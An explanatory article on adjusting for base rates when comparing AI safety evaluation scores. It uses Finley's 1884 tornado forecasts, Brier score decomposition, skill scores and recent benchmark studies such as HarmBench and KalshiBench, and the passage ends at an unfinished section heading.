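# Adjusting for base rates when comparing AI safety evaluation scores

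## Why raw scores from different tests cannot be compared

AI safety evaluations measure how often an AI system does something that people want to prevent, such as helping with a crime or confidently stating a falsehood. Most report the result as a percentage, which depends partly on the system and partly on how common the event was in the test, known as the base rate. Weather forecasters ran into this problem in the 1880s, and the field of forecast verification has since developed methods for separating a forecaster's performance from the frequency of the weather being forecast.

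The case that started it concerns tornadoes. In the spring of 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experimental programme that declared conditions in each of 18 districts favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, twice a day for most of three months. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results into four cells:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
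|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months after Finley's paper appeared, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who always predicted "no tornado" would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%. Gilbert traced the "serious fallacy" to the assumption that the two kinds of forecast were equally difficult, when tornadoes occurred on fewer than 2% of occasions.

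Finley almost certainly had some skill at forecasting tornadoes. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings, against a base rate of 1.8%, and the warnings caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes. *Understanding forecast verification statistics* (Mason, 2008) rounds these figures slightly and puts the probability of doing that well by random guessing at about 1 in 10^32. That probability doesn't show how much skill he had. The percentage correct can't show it either, because it depends mostly on 2,680 easy cases.

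Percent correct also misleads when we compare two of Finley's own results. His April forecasts were 98.2% correct and his eight-hour forecasts for May were 98.6% correct, but only the May forecasts did better than always forecasting "no tornado" would have. The monthly counts in Murphy's paper show 14 tornadoes among April's 934 forecasts, so always forecasting "no tornado" would have produced 14 errors, and Finley made 17. May also had 14 tornadoes, but among only 558 forecasts, and Finley made 8 errors.

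### Three quantities that people call base rates

Finley's problem had one base rate because the weather determined how often the events occurred. In an AI safety test, at least three different numbers are called the base rate, and a correction that suits one can be meaningless for another.

Raw scores from different tests cannot be compared partly because the tests contain different shares of harmful items. HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, is an extreme case. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, put all 400 of HarmBench's standard text requests to six models. A safe model should not fulfil any of them, so the base rate of harmful requests is 100%, and a program that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

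People also use "base rate" for the rate at which a given model fails. On those same 400 requests, with one fixed wording of the grading instructions, DeepSeek V3 gave harmful responses 37.5% of the time, GPT-4.1 5.2% and MiniMax M2 0.5%. The mix of items was identical, so these differences are what the test measures, and adjusting for them would remove the result. The failure rate does need to be corrected for when scoring something that predicts the failures, such as a monitor that flags bad responses or a model that states its confidence in its own answers.

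Deployment prevalence is how often a kind of request or event occurs in real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of weekly users have a conversation with explicit indicators. Counting by user gives three times the figure that counting by message does, even with a narrower definition. By contrast, all of the more than 1,000 conversations in OpenAI's test of the same behaviour concern self-harm or suicide, and staff picked them because they were likely to go wrong. GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour in 91% of them. OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests are "not representative of average production traffic", so the remaining 9% is not the share of ChatGPT conversations that go badly.

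A base rate is the share of cases in a test in which the event of interest occurs, so it depends on which event is chosen. On HarmBench it is 100% if the event is "the request is harmful" and 37.5% if the event is "DeepSeek V3's response is harmful". Neither figure measures how common these events are in deployment.

### Scores for stated probabilities

Finley's forecasts were a plain yes or no. Many later forecasts are probabilities, and some AI systems produce probabilities too. The standard way to grade them is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with outcomes coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a monitor reads three responses and gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 that they are harmful, and only the first one is:

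Brier score = [(0.9 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)²] / 3 = (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 3 ≈ 0.137

Nearly all of the penalty comes from the middle response, where the monitor leaned the wrong way.

The score of 0.137 is hard to interpret on its own. Mason points out that nobody can tell whether a Brier score of 0.1 is good without knowing the base rate. If the event happens half the time, a forecaster who knows only the base rate can always forecast 0.5 and score 0.25, so 0.1 is a large improvement. If the event happens one time in ten, that forecaster can always forecast 0.1 and score 0.09, which is better than 0.1. For this reason, Mason cautions against simply comparing the Brier scores of winter and summer rain forecasts where rain is more frequent in one season. Forecasters address this by splitting the Brier score into three parts, one of which depends only on the base rate, or by computing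 skill scores, which measure improvement over a reference such as always forecasting the base rate.

Calibration error is a narrower measure, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then answers another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the gaps are 20 and 0 points, so its calibration error is 10 points. A model can reduce this error to zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, but that confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The event being predicted is a correct answer, so the base rate is the model's own accuracy, and two models that take the same test will usually have different base rates.

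A score should also be proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. The Brier score, where lower is better, is proper. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 0.7 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49) and 0.30 by claiming certainty. If the score used the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, the honest forecast would average 0.42 and the exaggerated one 0.30, so exaggerating would give the better score. Wilson and Ebert, in *What does "hedging" a forecast mean*, describe this as playing the score. Under an improper score, a gap between two models may come entirely from how they exploit the rule rather than from what they know.

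But propriety applies only to probability forecasts, and most AI safety tests don't collect any. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them, or 79%, rely mainly or only on proportions of binary outcomes (biased or unbiased, attack succeeded or failed, harmful or harmless). They coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact count as indicative, but it is well over half. Nobody can calculate a Brier score from a pass rate alone, so any adjustment to most published safety results has to start from counts like Finley's. Yu and colleagues also object to presenting such proportions as the "probability" of unsafe behaviour, because they are frequencies on a particular set of prompts, typically reported without a confidence interval.

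### What the comparison is for

Murphy recounts that in 1891 another meteorologist, Clayton, gave three reasons for verifying forecasts: to see how close they come to perfection, to compare forecasts made in different places, and to compare forecasts made in the same place at different times. Clayton thought the methods then in use failed at all three, partly because they ignored how often the weather in question occurred at each place. People compare AI safety scores for similar reasons. They want to rank models, estimate risk in use, or follow a trend.

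*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, uses OpenAI figures to show how much results on a test called Challenging Prompts can differ from the rate of the same kinds of bad output in ChatGPT traffic after release. The test consists of real user prompts that had previously drawn bad behaviour from models.

| Model | Sexual content: unsafe on test | Sexual content: per 100,000 turns in use | Violence: unsafe on test | Violence: per 100,000 turns in use |
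|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 | 14.5% | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 | 9.1% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 110.2 | 16.9% | 13.7 |

In use, disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.4 was eight times as common as disallowed violence, even though the model failed the test two and a half times as often on violence as on sexual content. Someone estimating the risk from the test alone would worry about violence first. The difference is probably partly because sexual content comes up more often in deployment. Yu and colleagues cite figures from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, in which the prevalence of sexual content is 5.9% and that of violence and extremism combined is 0.8%.

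The test can also get the trend wrong. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate for sexual content fell by about 40% on the test but rose by two thirds in use. Across nine categories and three successive releases, the test got the direction of change right in 16 of 27 cases, not much better than chance. The production figures also have weaknesses. They cover a filtered slice of ChatGPT traffic, and an AI grader produced them. The median variation within one model's time in service was also larger than the median change from one model to the next, so small changes in the production figures may mean little. The test can still be useful for ranking models by how well they handle the same hard prompts.

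The adjustment depends on how the scores will be used. Ranking models by failure rate on one test requires no correction for the share of harmful items, because every model was tested on the same items. A correction is needed when the scores come from different tests, or when they grade each model's confidence in its own answers. Estimating risk in use requires weighting failure rates by how common each type of request is in deployment. Tracking a trend mainly requires a fixed reference, because test items and user habits change over time.

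Even a test with realistic prompts can suit one of these purposes and not another. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and compared the resulting failure rates with production rates. The predictions were within roughly a factor of three on average. Because the rates spanned four orders of magnitude, that is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but much too coarse to rank two models whose rates differ by half. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models within each category, the WildChat and production rankings had a mean correlation of 0.57, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

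### Differences that have nothing to do with base rates

Adjusting for base rates assumes that the two scores measure comparable things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses attack success rates, the share of adversarial attempts that a judge rules to have produced the harmful output, but its argument applies to scores in general. A score estimates some underlying quantity. Comparing two scores makes sense if the two quantities are worth comparing and each score is a valid measurement of its own quantity. The paper gives the analogy of a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Neither more data nor a base-rate correction would make that comparison valid.

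Item difficulty is the simplest difference between tests that a base-rate correction does not remove. Every HarmBench request is harmful, so the base rate is 100% in each of its categories. Yet Zhang's harmful-response rates, averaged over models and grading instructions, were 15.0% for cybercrime, 3.4% for illegal activities and zero for harassment. A test made up mostly of harassment requests would therefore make any of the six models look safer. Clayton had noticed a similar effect in weather forecasting, where the percentage of successful forecasts rises when conditions are settled.

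Grading can change a score by more than most real differences between models do. Zhang graded the same responses with the same judge model, using 12 wordings of the judge's instructions that shared one definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The safest and least safe models ranked the same under every wording, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flipped between wordings in 84% of statistical resamples. Zhang had no human labels to check which wording was most accurate.

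The same responses can receive very different safety scores under different grading procedures. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) separated the prompts from the scorers in five safety benchmarks and ran all 25 combinations on 13 open-source models. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of responses unsafe. For the same responses, the rate was about 45% with the StrongREJECT scorer, 35% with HarmEval's, 29% with HEx-PHI's and 12% with JailbreakBench's. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's requires specific harmful detail. An analyst who saw only the 97% and the 12% might mistake them for two base rates and try to correct for the gap, which would hide the difference in how the scorers define "unsafe".

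The disagreement between benchmarks is greater for some harms than for others. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order within each category of harm. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud and deception but only 0.29 for privacy, even though all five benchmarks derive their categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the analysis exploratory, and categories with the same label may contain different prompts, but a model's privacy score on one benchmark is evidently a poor predictor of its privacy score on another.

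Even the direction of a change in score can depend on the test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that was further trained on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. After this training, the model gave harmful responses much less often than the original on one benchmark of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench, but more often on another, BeaverTails-Intent.

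## Splitting the Brier score into three parts

In 1973 Murphy, who later wrote the history of Finley's forecasts, published the identity that splits the Brier score:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities were from the observed event rates, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated cases with different event rates. Higher resolution is better, so it is subtracted in the Brier score. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the base rate, and the forecaster can't change it.

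### Deriving the identity

Murphy's own derivation was long and partly geometric, but *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gets there with a few lines of algebra. Sort the forecasts into groups, so that all the forecasts in a group state the same probability. For each group, let f be the stated probability, r the share of cases in which the event happened, and w the group's share of all cases. Each case in which the event happened costs (f − 1)², and each of the others costs f². The average cost in the group is therefore

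r(f − 1)² + (1 − r)f² = f² − 2fr + r

Adding and subtracting r² turns this into

(f − r)² + r(1 − r)

The piece (f − r)² is zero if the group is calibrated. The piece r(1 − r) remains even then, because the event happened in some of the cases and not in others, and the forecaster gave them all the same number. Averaging over all the groups gives

Brier score = Σ w(f − r)² + Σ w r(1 − r)

The sum on the left is the reliability term. The sum on the right still mixes the forecaster's work with the base rate. Because the group rates average out to p, it equals p − Σ w r². The spread of the group rates around the base rate, Σ w(r − p)², equals Σ w r² − p². Adding these two expressions leaves p − p², so

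Σ w r(1 − r) = p(1 − p) − Σ w(r − p)²

and the full identity is

Brier score = Σ w(f − r)² − Σ w(r − p)² + p(1 − p)

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) presents the last step as a case of the law of total variance. The outcomes, coded 0 and 1, have a total variance of p(1 − p), which is the sum of the variance between the groups (the resolution term) and the variance within them.

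There is a simpler way to read the result, due to Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*. Take the forecasts as issued, then make a recalibrated set by replacing each stated probability with the event rate of its group, and a third set that always states the base rate. Score all three against the same outcomes:

- reliability = score of the issued forecasts − score of the recalibrated forecasts
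- resolution = score of the base-rate forecast − score of the recalibrated forecasts
- uncertainty = score of the base-rate forecast

The reliability term is how much the forecaster would lower the Brier score by correcting the forecasts without learning anything new about the cases. Resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts would score than those of someone who knew only the base rate.

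### A forecaster with no discrimination and a tenfold better score

Suppose that two test suites each ask a monitor for the probability that a response is harmful. Both monitors are perfectly calibrated.

| | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Forecasts | 0.2 for half the items, 0.6 for the other half | 0.02 for every item |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0 |
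| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.0196 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.0196 |

In suite A the two groups have event rates of 0.2 and 0.6. Each is 0.2 away from the base rate, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04, and the Brier score is 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20. The monitor on suite B gives every response the same number and can't tell a harmful one from a harmless one. Its Brier score is still ten times lower, entirely because harmful responses are rare in its suite. (A skill score, the subject of the next section, would give the monitor on suite A 17% and the one on suite B zero.)

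Now suppose that the monitor on suite A is overconfident and outputs 0.1 and 0.9 where it should output 0.2 and 0.6. It sorts the responses as well as before, so resolution is still 0.04, but the reliability term rises to (0.1² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.05 and the Brier score to 0.25. A constant forecast of the base rate, 0.4, would have scored 0.24. Whenever the reliability term is larger than resolution, a user who takes the forecasts at face value would do better with the base rate, even though the forecasts contain information.

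Choosing a different proper score doesn't solve the problem. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score splits into the same three kinds of term, including for events with more than two outcomes. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is about 0.59 for the calibrated monitor on suite A and 0.098 for the uninformative one on suite B, so the uninformative monitor still looks six times better.

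In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) report a real case close to suite B's monitor. They had a small language model with 2 billion parameters answer 10,705 questions, nearly all from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. About 81% of the answers were right. They compared several ways of predicting which answers were right, including asking the model to state its confidence with each answer and training a simple classifier to predict correctness from the model's internal state.

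| Source of the probability | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| Trained classifier | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 |
| Always the base rate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Only the resolution column predicts that the classifier filters out wrong answers much better than stated confidence does. Stated confidence has a third of the classifier's calibration error, and all three rows have nearly the same Brier score. But accepting every answer with a stated confidence above 0.5 would have let through almost all of them, and 82% would have been right, compared with 80% with no filter. With the classifier, 95% of the accepted answers were right, and 76% of the correct answers were accepted.

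### Which terms can be compared between tests

The uncertainty term depends only on the test's base rate. It is largest, at 0.25, when the event happens half the time, and falls towards zero as the event becomes very rare or very common. It cancels when you subtract the Brier scores of two forecasters who answered the same questions. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI agents with prediction-market prices, uses this to express the gap between an agent's Brier score and the market's as the agent's gain in resolution plus its reduction in the reliability term. The uncertainty term doesn't cancel when the scores come from tests with different base rates.

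Comparing resolution alone across the suites also fails, because resolution can never exceed uncertainty. It equals uncertainty minus Σ w r(1 − r), and that sum can't be negative. A perfect forecaster on suite B, which would assign 1 to every harmful response and 0 to all the others, would have a resolution of 0.0196, half that of the mediocre monitor on suite A.

Dividing resolution by uncertainty puts both suites on the same scale, from 0 to 1. The ratio is 0.04/0.24, or 17%, for the monitor on suite A and 100% for the perfect forecaster on suite B. By the law of total variance, this ratio is the share of the variance in outcomes that the forecasts account for, much like R² in a regression.

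Of the three terms, reliability is the closest to being comparable across tests without adjustment. It is an average squared gap between probabilities, so a value of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points on any test. But the same forecasting habit can produce very different values at different base rates. A monitor that always outputs 0 has a reliability term of 0.4² = 0.16 on suite A and 0.02² = 0.0004 on suite B. One that always outputs 0.04 on suite B doubles the true risk and also gets 0.0004. A tiny reliability term on a test of rare events is therefore weak evidence of good calibration. The term can also be larger on suite B, since a monitor that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.01 on suite A and 0.23 on suite B.

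### Estimating the terms from a real test

The identity is exact when a forecaster uses a few distinct probabilities. Many systems produce numbers like 0.8137, so almost every forecast forms its own group. With one forecast per group, each group's event rate is 0 or 1, the reliability term equals the Brier score, and resolution equals uncertainty, so even a useless forecaster appears to discriminate perfectly. Analysts avoid this by pooling similar forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and treating each bin as a group.

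The results can then depend heavily on the bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted the event rate in each bin against the stated probability for 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. Using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins produced drastically different plots of the same forecasts.

Bins also break the arithmetic, because the forecasts inside a bin are no longer identical. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that the sum needs two more terms:

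Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance

Within-bin variance is the spread of the forecasts inside each bin. Within-bin covariance is large when the event tends to follow the higher forecasts inside a bin, which means the forecaster made useful distinctions that the bins erased. For 4,928 forecasts of whether the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal, the true Brier score was 0.19, but with few bins the sum of the usual three terms was up to 25% higher.

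Researchers don't agree on where to put the leftover. Stephenson and colleagues add it to resolution, which then varies less with the width of the bins. Siegert defines the terms as score differences, so they always add up exactly, and the leftover ends up in reliability. Both terms also depend on how the forecasts are recalibrated. Siegert analysed 27 years of forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the previous one, which had a Brier score of 0.139. Recalibrating with five bins gave a reliability term of 0.022 and a resolution of 0.125. For the same forecasts and outcomes, recalibrating with a smooth logistic curve cut reliability by more than half, to 0.010, and lowered resolution to 0.113.

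Small samples inflate the reliability term. Suppose a perfectly calibrated monitor assigns a 0.2 probability of harm to each of ten responses, and each has a true 20% chance of being harmful. Often 1 or 3 of them will be harmful instead of 2, and the squared gap between 0.2 and the observed rate will average 0.2 × 0.8/10 = 0.016. With 1,000 responses, this average falls to 0.00016. It also depends on the event rate, so ten responses with a 2% chance of harm would add only about 0.002. Two equally well calibrated monitors can therefore get different reliability terms just because one suite is smaller or has event rates closer to a half.

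*A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) shows that the standard method overestimates reliability, underestimates uncertainty, and can either overestimate or underestimate resolution. The paper also proves that no decomposition can be free of bias and proposes one with less of it. However, the corrected estimates vary more from sample to sample. Siegert (2013) discusses this effect, along with formulas for the sampling variance of each term.

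A related problem affects tests that grade a model's confidence against its average accuracy over several attempts at the same question. If the true accuracy is a and the model makes k attempts, chance alone adds a(1 − a)/k to the Brier score. At 50% accuracy and ten attempts, that is 0.025, which is more than the whole Brier score on suite B. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts an estimate of this noise from each score. For one model on one dataset, the subtraction lowers every confidence method's score by the same amount, so the methods' ranking stays the same. Because the subtraction changes the absolute scores, omitting it does the most harm in comparisons between tests.

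Dimitriadis and colleagues solve the problem of choosing bins fairly well by using isotonic regression, which sets the bins from the data. They order the forecasts from lowest to highest and find the event rate for each forecast value. Wherever a group has a higher event rate than the next group up, they merge the two, and they continue until the rates never fall as the forecasts rise. The final groups are the bins, and their event rates are the recalibrated forecasts. The resulting terms add up exactly to the Brier score and are never negative. They equal Murphy's terms when the event rates already rise with the stated probabilities.

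This method gave a reliability term of 0.066 and a resolution of 0.044 at Niamey for the 52-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which many consider the best in the world. With uncertainty at 0.244, the ensemble's Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate. A statistical model built only from past data had a reliability term of 0.017 and a resolution of 0.056, for a Brier score of 0.206.

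Isotonic regression doesn't remove the small-sample bias, because it fits the recalibration to the same outcomes used to compute the score. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, recommend learning the recalibration on separate data, or rotating which part of the data is used to learn it. Most safety tests have too few items for this, so their reliability terms need at least an error range.

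### Language models rating their own answers

Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, applied the split to language models' assessments of their own work. They gave 12 models 38 tasks in eight domains, such as coding, mathematics and understanding people. The tasks formed a standard set from BIG-Bench, an older collection, and a hard set from more recent benchmarks, with about 400 items per domain in each set. After each answer, the model rated itself from 1 to 10 on seven scales: confidence, effort, ability, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem and how far the task had served its goals. The study tested only whether these ratings predict which answers are right, and doesn't assume that they reflect real introspection.

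To get something like probabilities, they stretched each model's ratings on each scale to run from 0 to 1, and reversed the effort scale so that low effort counted as a prediction of success. They then sorted the ratings into bins of roughly equal size. Averaging their figures over the 12 models gives:

| Rating | Standard: reliability | Standard: resolution | Hard: reliability | Hard: resolution |
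|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| Ability | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.175 | 0.027 |
| Confidence | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.202 | 0.020 |

Effort had better reliability and resolution than confidence on both sets of tasks. On the hard tasks, the reliability term for confidence was larger than the resolution term for all 12 models, though by only 0.001 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each model's scaled confidence was therefore a worse predictor of whether a given answer was right than the model's overall accuracy, used as the prediction for every answer. Scaled effort beat that baseline for seven of the 12 models.

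The resolution figures are more trustworthy than the reliability figures, because the size of the reliability term depends partly on how the ratings are converted to probabilities. A rating of 7 out of 10 isn't a claim to be right 70% of the time, and if a model never rates itself below 6, the stretching turns a 6 into a forecast of zero. Stretching or shifting the ratings doesn't change resolution, because the same answers stay in the same bins.

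Much of the rise in the reliability term for confidence, from 0.059 to 0.202, probably comes from the base rate. A model that puts 0.9 on every answer gets a reliability term of 0.0025 if it is right 85% of the time and 0.36 if it is right 30% of the time, even though it behaves the same way in both cases. A low reliability term can also mislead. On the hard tasks, pleasantness had a lower reliability term than confidence (0.107 against 0.202) but also a lower resolution (0.013 against 0.020). Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute its apparently good calibration to ratings that cluster near the middle of the scale whether the answer is right or wrong.

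The published comparison leaves out uncertainty. That is fine for comparing scales within one model, where uncertainty is constant, but uncertainty varies between models because it depends on each model's accuracy. Gemini 3.0 Flash got 52.4% of the hard tasks right and Llama 3.3 70B got 26.6%, so their uncertainty terms are 0.249 and 0.195. On the effort scale, Gemini has slightly higher resolution, 0.052 against 0.050. Dividing by uncertainty reverses the order, giving 21% for Gemini and 26% for Llama. The raw gap is small enough to be noise, but ranking the models by the published resolution figures would still put these two in the wrong order.

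### What recalibration can and cannot repair

A large reliability term is often the cheapest fault to fix. The developer collects some past forecasts and outcomes, learns what each stated probability has been worth, and translates new forecasts accordingly. Low resolution is harder to interpret, because the forecaster may be wasting information or there may be none to use. Murphy's identity can't distinguish these. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado separate them with a different three-way split, which holds for any proper score:

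expected score = reliability + grouping + irreducible uncertainty

The grouping term is the increase in the Brier score from giving the same probability to cases that a forecaster could have distinguished using the available information. Irreducible uncertainty is the expected Brier score of the best possible forecaster with that information. The two terms add up to the uncertainty term minus the resolution term in Murphy's decomposition.

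In their example, the event happens 90% of the time in half the cases and 10% of the time in the other half, and the forecaster always predicts 0.5. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so the reliability term is zero. The grouping term is 0.4² = 0.16 and the irreducible part is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which add up to the Brier score of 0.25. Recalibration can't help, because it would still give every case the same forecast. A forecaster could reduce the grouping term by using more of the available information, but lowering the irreducible part would require better information.

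Recalibration would therefore help one of the two systems that Alves and Vermeersch compared much more than the other. Removing the classifier's reliability term would cut its Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.09, whereas the score for the model's stated confidence would stay at about 0.15. The same holds for Llama 3.3 70B on the hard tasks. Its scaled confidence has a Brier score of about 0.43, and perfect recalibration would lower it to 0.18, barely better than the 0.195 from stating its overall accuracy. Recalibrated effort would score about 0.145.

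Recalibration usually preserves the order of the forecasts, apart from ties. A monitor that flags the 1% of responses it scores highest will flag the same ones before and after recalibration. The reliability term hardly matters for that use, but it does matter when someone reads the score as a probability or sets a threshold such as "review anything above 10%". Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also warn that averaging several calibrated forecasters generally produces an uncalibrated one, so a combined monitor needs its own recalibration.

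The grouping term also shows that dividing resolution by uncertainty adjusts for how common an event is but not for how predictable it is. Suppose the available information in suite B identifies one response in five as having a 10% chance of being harmful and the rest as safe. The best possible monitor would then have a resolution of 0.0016, or 8% of uncertainty. That is less than half the 17% of the monitor on suite A, even though the suite A monitor may be far from the best possible. Measuring predictability requires the true chance of harm for each item, and outside simulations the best substitute is usually a stronger model's estimate.

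## Skill scores measured against a base-rate forecast

Dividing resolution by uncertainty put the two suites on one scale, but it ignored miscalibration. A skill score counts miscalibration as well. It expresses a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the improvement that a perfect forecast would make:

skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

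A perfect forecast scores 1, the reference scores 0, and anything worse than the reference has a negative score. The formula works for any measure of accuracy, including the percentage correct. Finley got 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts right, while always forecasting "no tornado" would have got 2,752 right. His skill score for percentage correct was therefore (2,708 − 2,752)/(2,803 − 2,752) = −44/51, or −0.86.

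Meteorologists introduced skill scores to compare forecasts of different situations, where a better raw score may only mean that the events were easier to predict (Gneiting and Raftery, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, 2005).

A perfect Brier score is 0, so the formula simplifies to

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / reference Brier score

The usual reference is climatology, a forecast that always states the long-run base rate. Analysts often take that rate from the test itself. The reference's Brier score is then the uncertainty term, p(1 − p), and substituting Murphy's identity gives

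1 − (reliability − resolution + uncertainty)/uncertainty = (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty

The calibrated monitor on suite A has a skill score of 0.04/0.24 = 0.167, and the monitor on suite B that gives every response the same number has a skill score of zero. Their raw Brier scores, 0.20 and 0.0196, ranked them in the opposite order. The overconfident version of the suite A monitor, with a reliability term of 0.05, has a skill score of −0.04.

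Small calibration errors have a large effect on the skill score when events are rare, because the score's denominator is small. A monitor that always outputs 0.05 on suite B is three percentage points too high. Its reliability term is 0.03² = 0.0009, and its skill score is −0.0009/0.0196 = −0.046. On suite A, the same three-point error (always outputting 0.43) lowers the skill score by only 0.004. A monitor that always outputs 0.5 scores −0.04 on suite A and −11.8 on suite B.

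Forecasts can be informative and still have a negative skill score. In Alves and Vermeersch's comparison, the small model's stated confidence has a skill score of about 0.04 and the trained classifier about −0.04, even though the classifier was the better filter. Anyone who publishes a skill score should publish the reliability and resolution terms beside it.

The name can also mislead, because some "skill scores" don't use a base rate. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark that replays world events to AI agents, uses "Brier skill score" for 1 minus the sum of squared errors over the possible answers to a question. An agent that declines to answer scores zero. In the paper's worked example, an agent gives the Seattle Seahawks a 55% chance of winning the Super Bowl, the Chiefs 25% and the 49ers 10%. Seattle wins, and the agent scores 0.725.

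### KalshiBench

Most published skill scores for language models come from forecasting questions, where the outcome is a matter of record. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from the US prediction market Kalshi, and gave 300 of them to five models. All 300 resolved after October 1, 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models. The answer was "yes" to 40% of them, so always forecasting 40% would have scored 0.24. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than that:

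| Model | Brier score | Skill score | "No" answers | Stated probabilities below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.227 | 0.057 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.339 | −0.407 | 204 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.346 | −0.437 | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.347 | −0.446 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 0.433 | −0.799 | 231 | 1 |

Nel gives no confidence intervals, but the published table of stated probabilities and event rates is enough to calculate a rough one for Claude. Claude's Brier score differs from the base rate's by about 0.014, with a standard error of about 0.014. The 95% interval for Claude's skill score is therefore roughly −0.06 to 0.17, so 300 questions are too few to show that Claude beat the base rate.

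The last two columns show a more serious problem with the large negative scores. The prompt asked each model to answer yes or no, and then to give its confidence from 0 to 100 that the answer was "yes". A model that is 90% sure of "no" should write 10. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. It was almost certainly giving its confidence in its own answer, which the scoring then treated as confidence in "yes".

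Two other results in the paper support this reading. GPT-5.2 stated a confidence of 90 or more on 104 questions, and only 33.7% of those resolved "yes", which Nel describes as worse than chance. But another table shows that the model's answers at that confidence level were wrong only 27.7% of the time. Both figures can be right only if at least about 40 of the 104 answers were "no".

Rescoring GPT-5.2 on that basis from the averages in Nel's tables gives a Brier score of about 0.247 and a skill score just below zero. The other models except Claude show a milder form of the same mismatch, and the same rescoring puts all five models' skill scores between about −0.1 and 0.1. The published ranking seems to depend mostly on which models followed the instruction about what the number meant. It is poor evidence that GPT-5.2 forecasts much worse than the base rate, or for one of the paper's main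 conclusions, that extended reasoning damages calibration.

### A larger test in 2026

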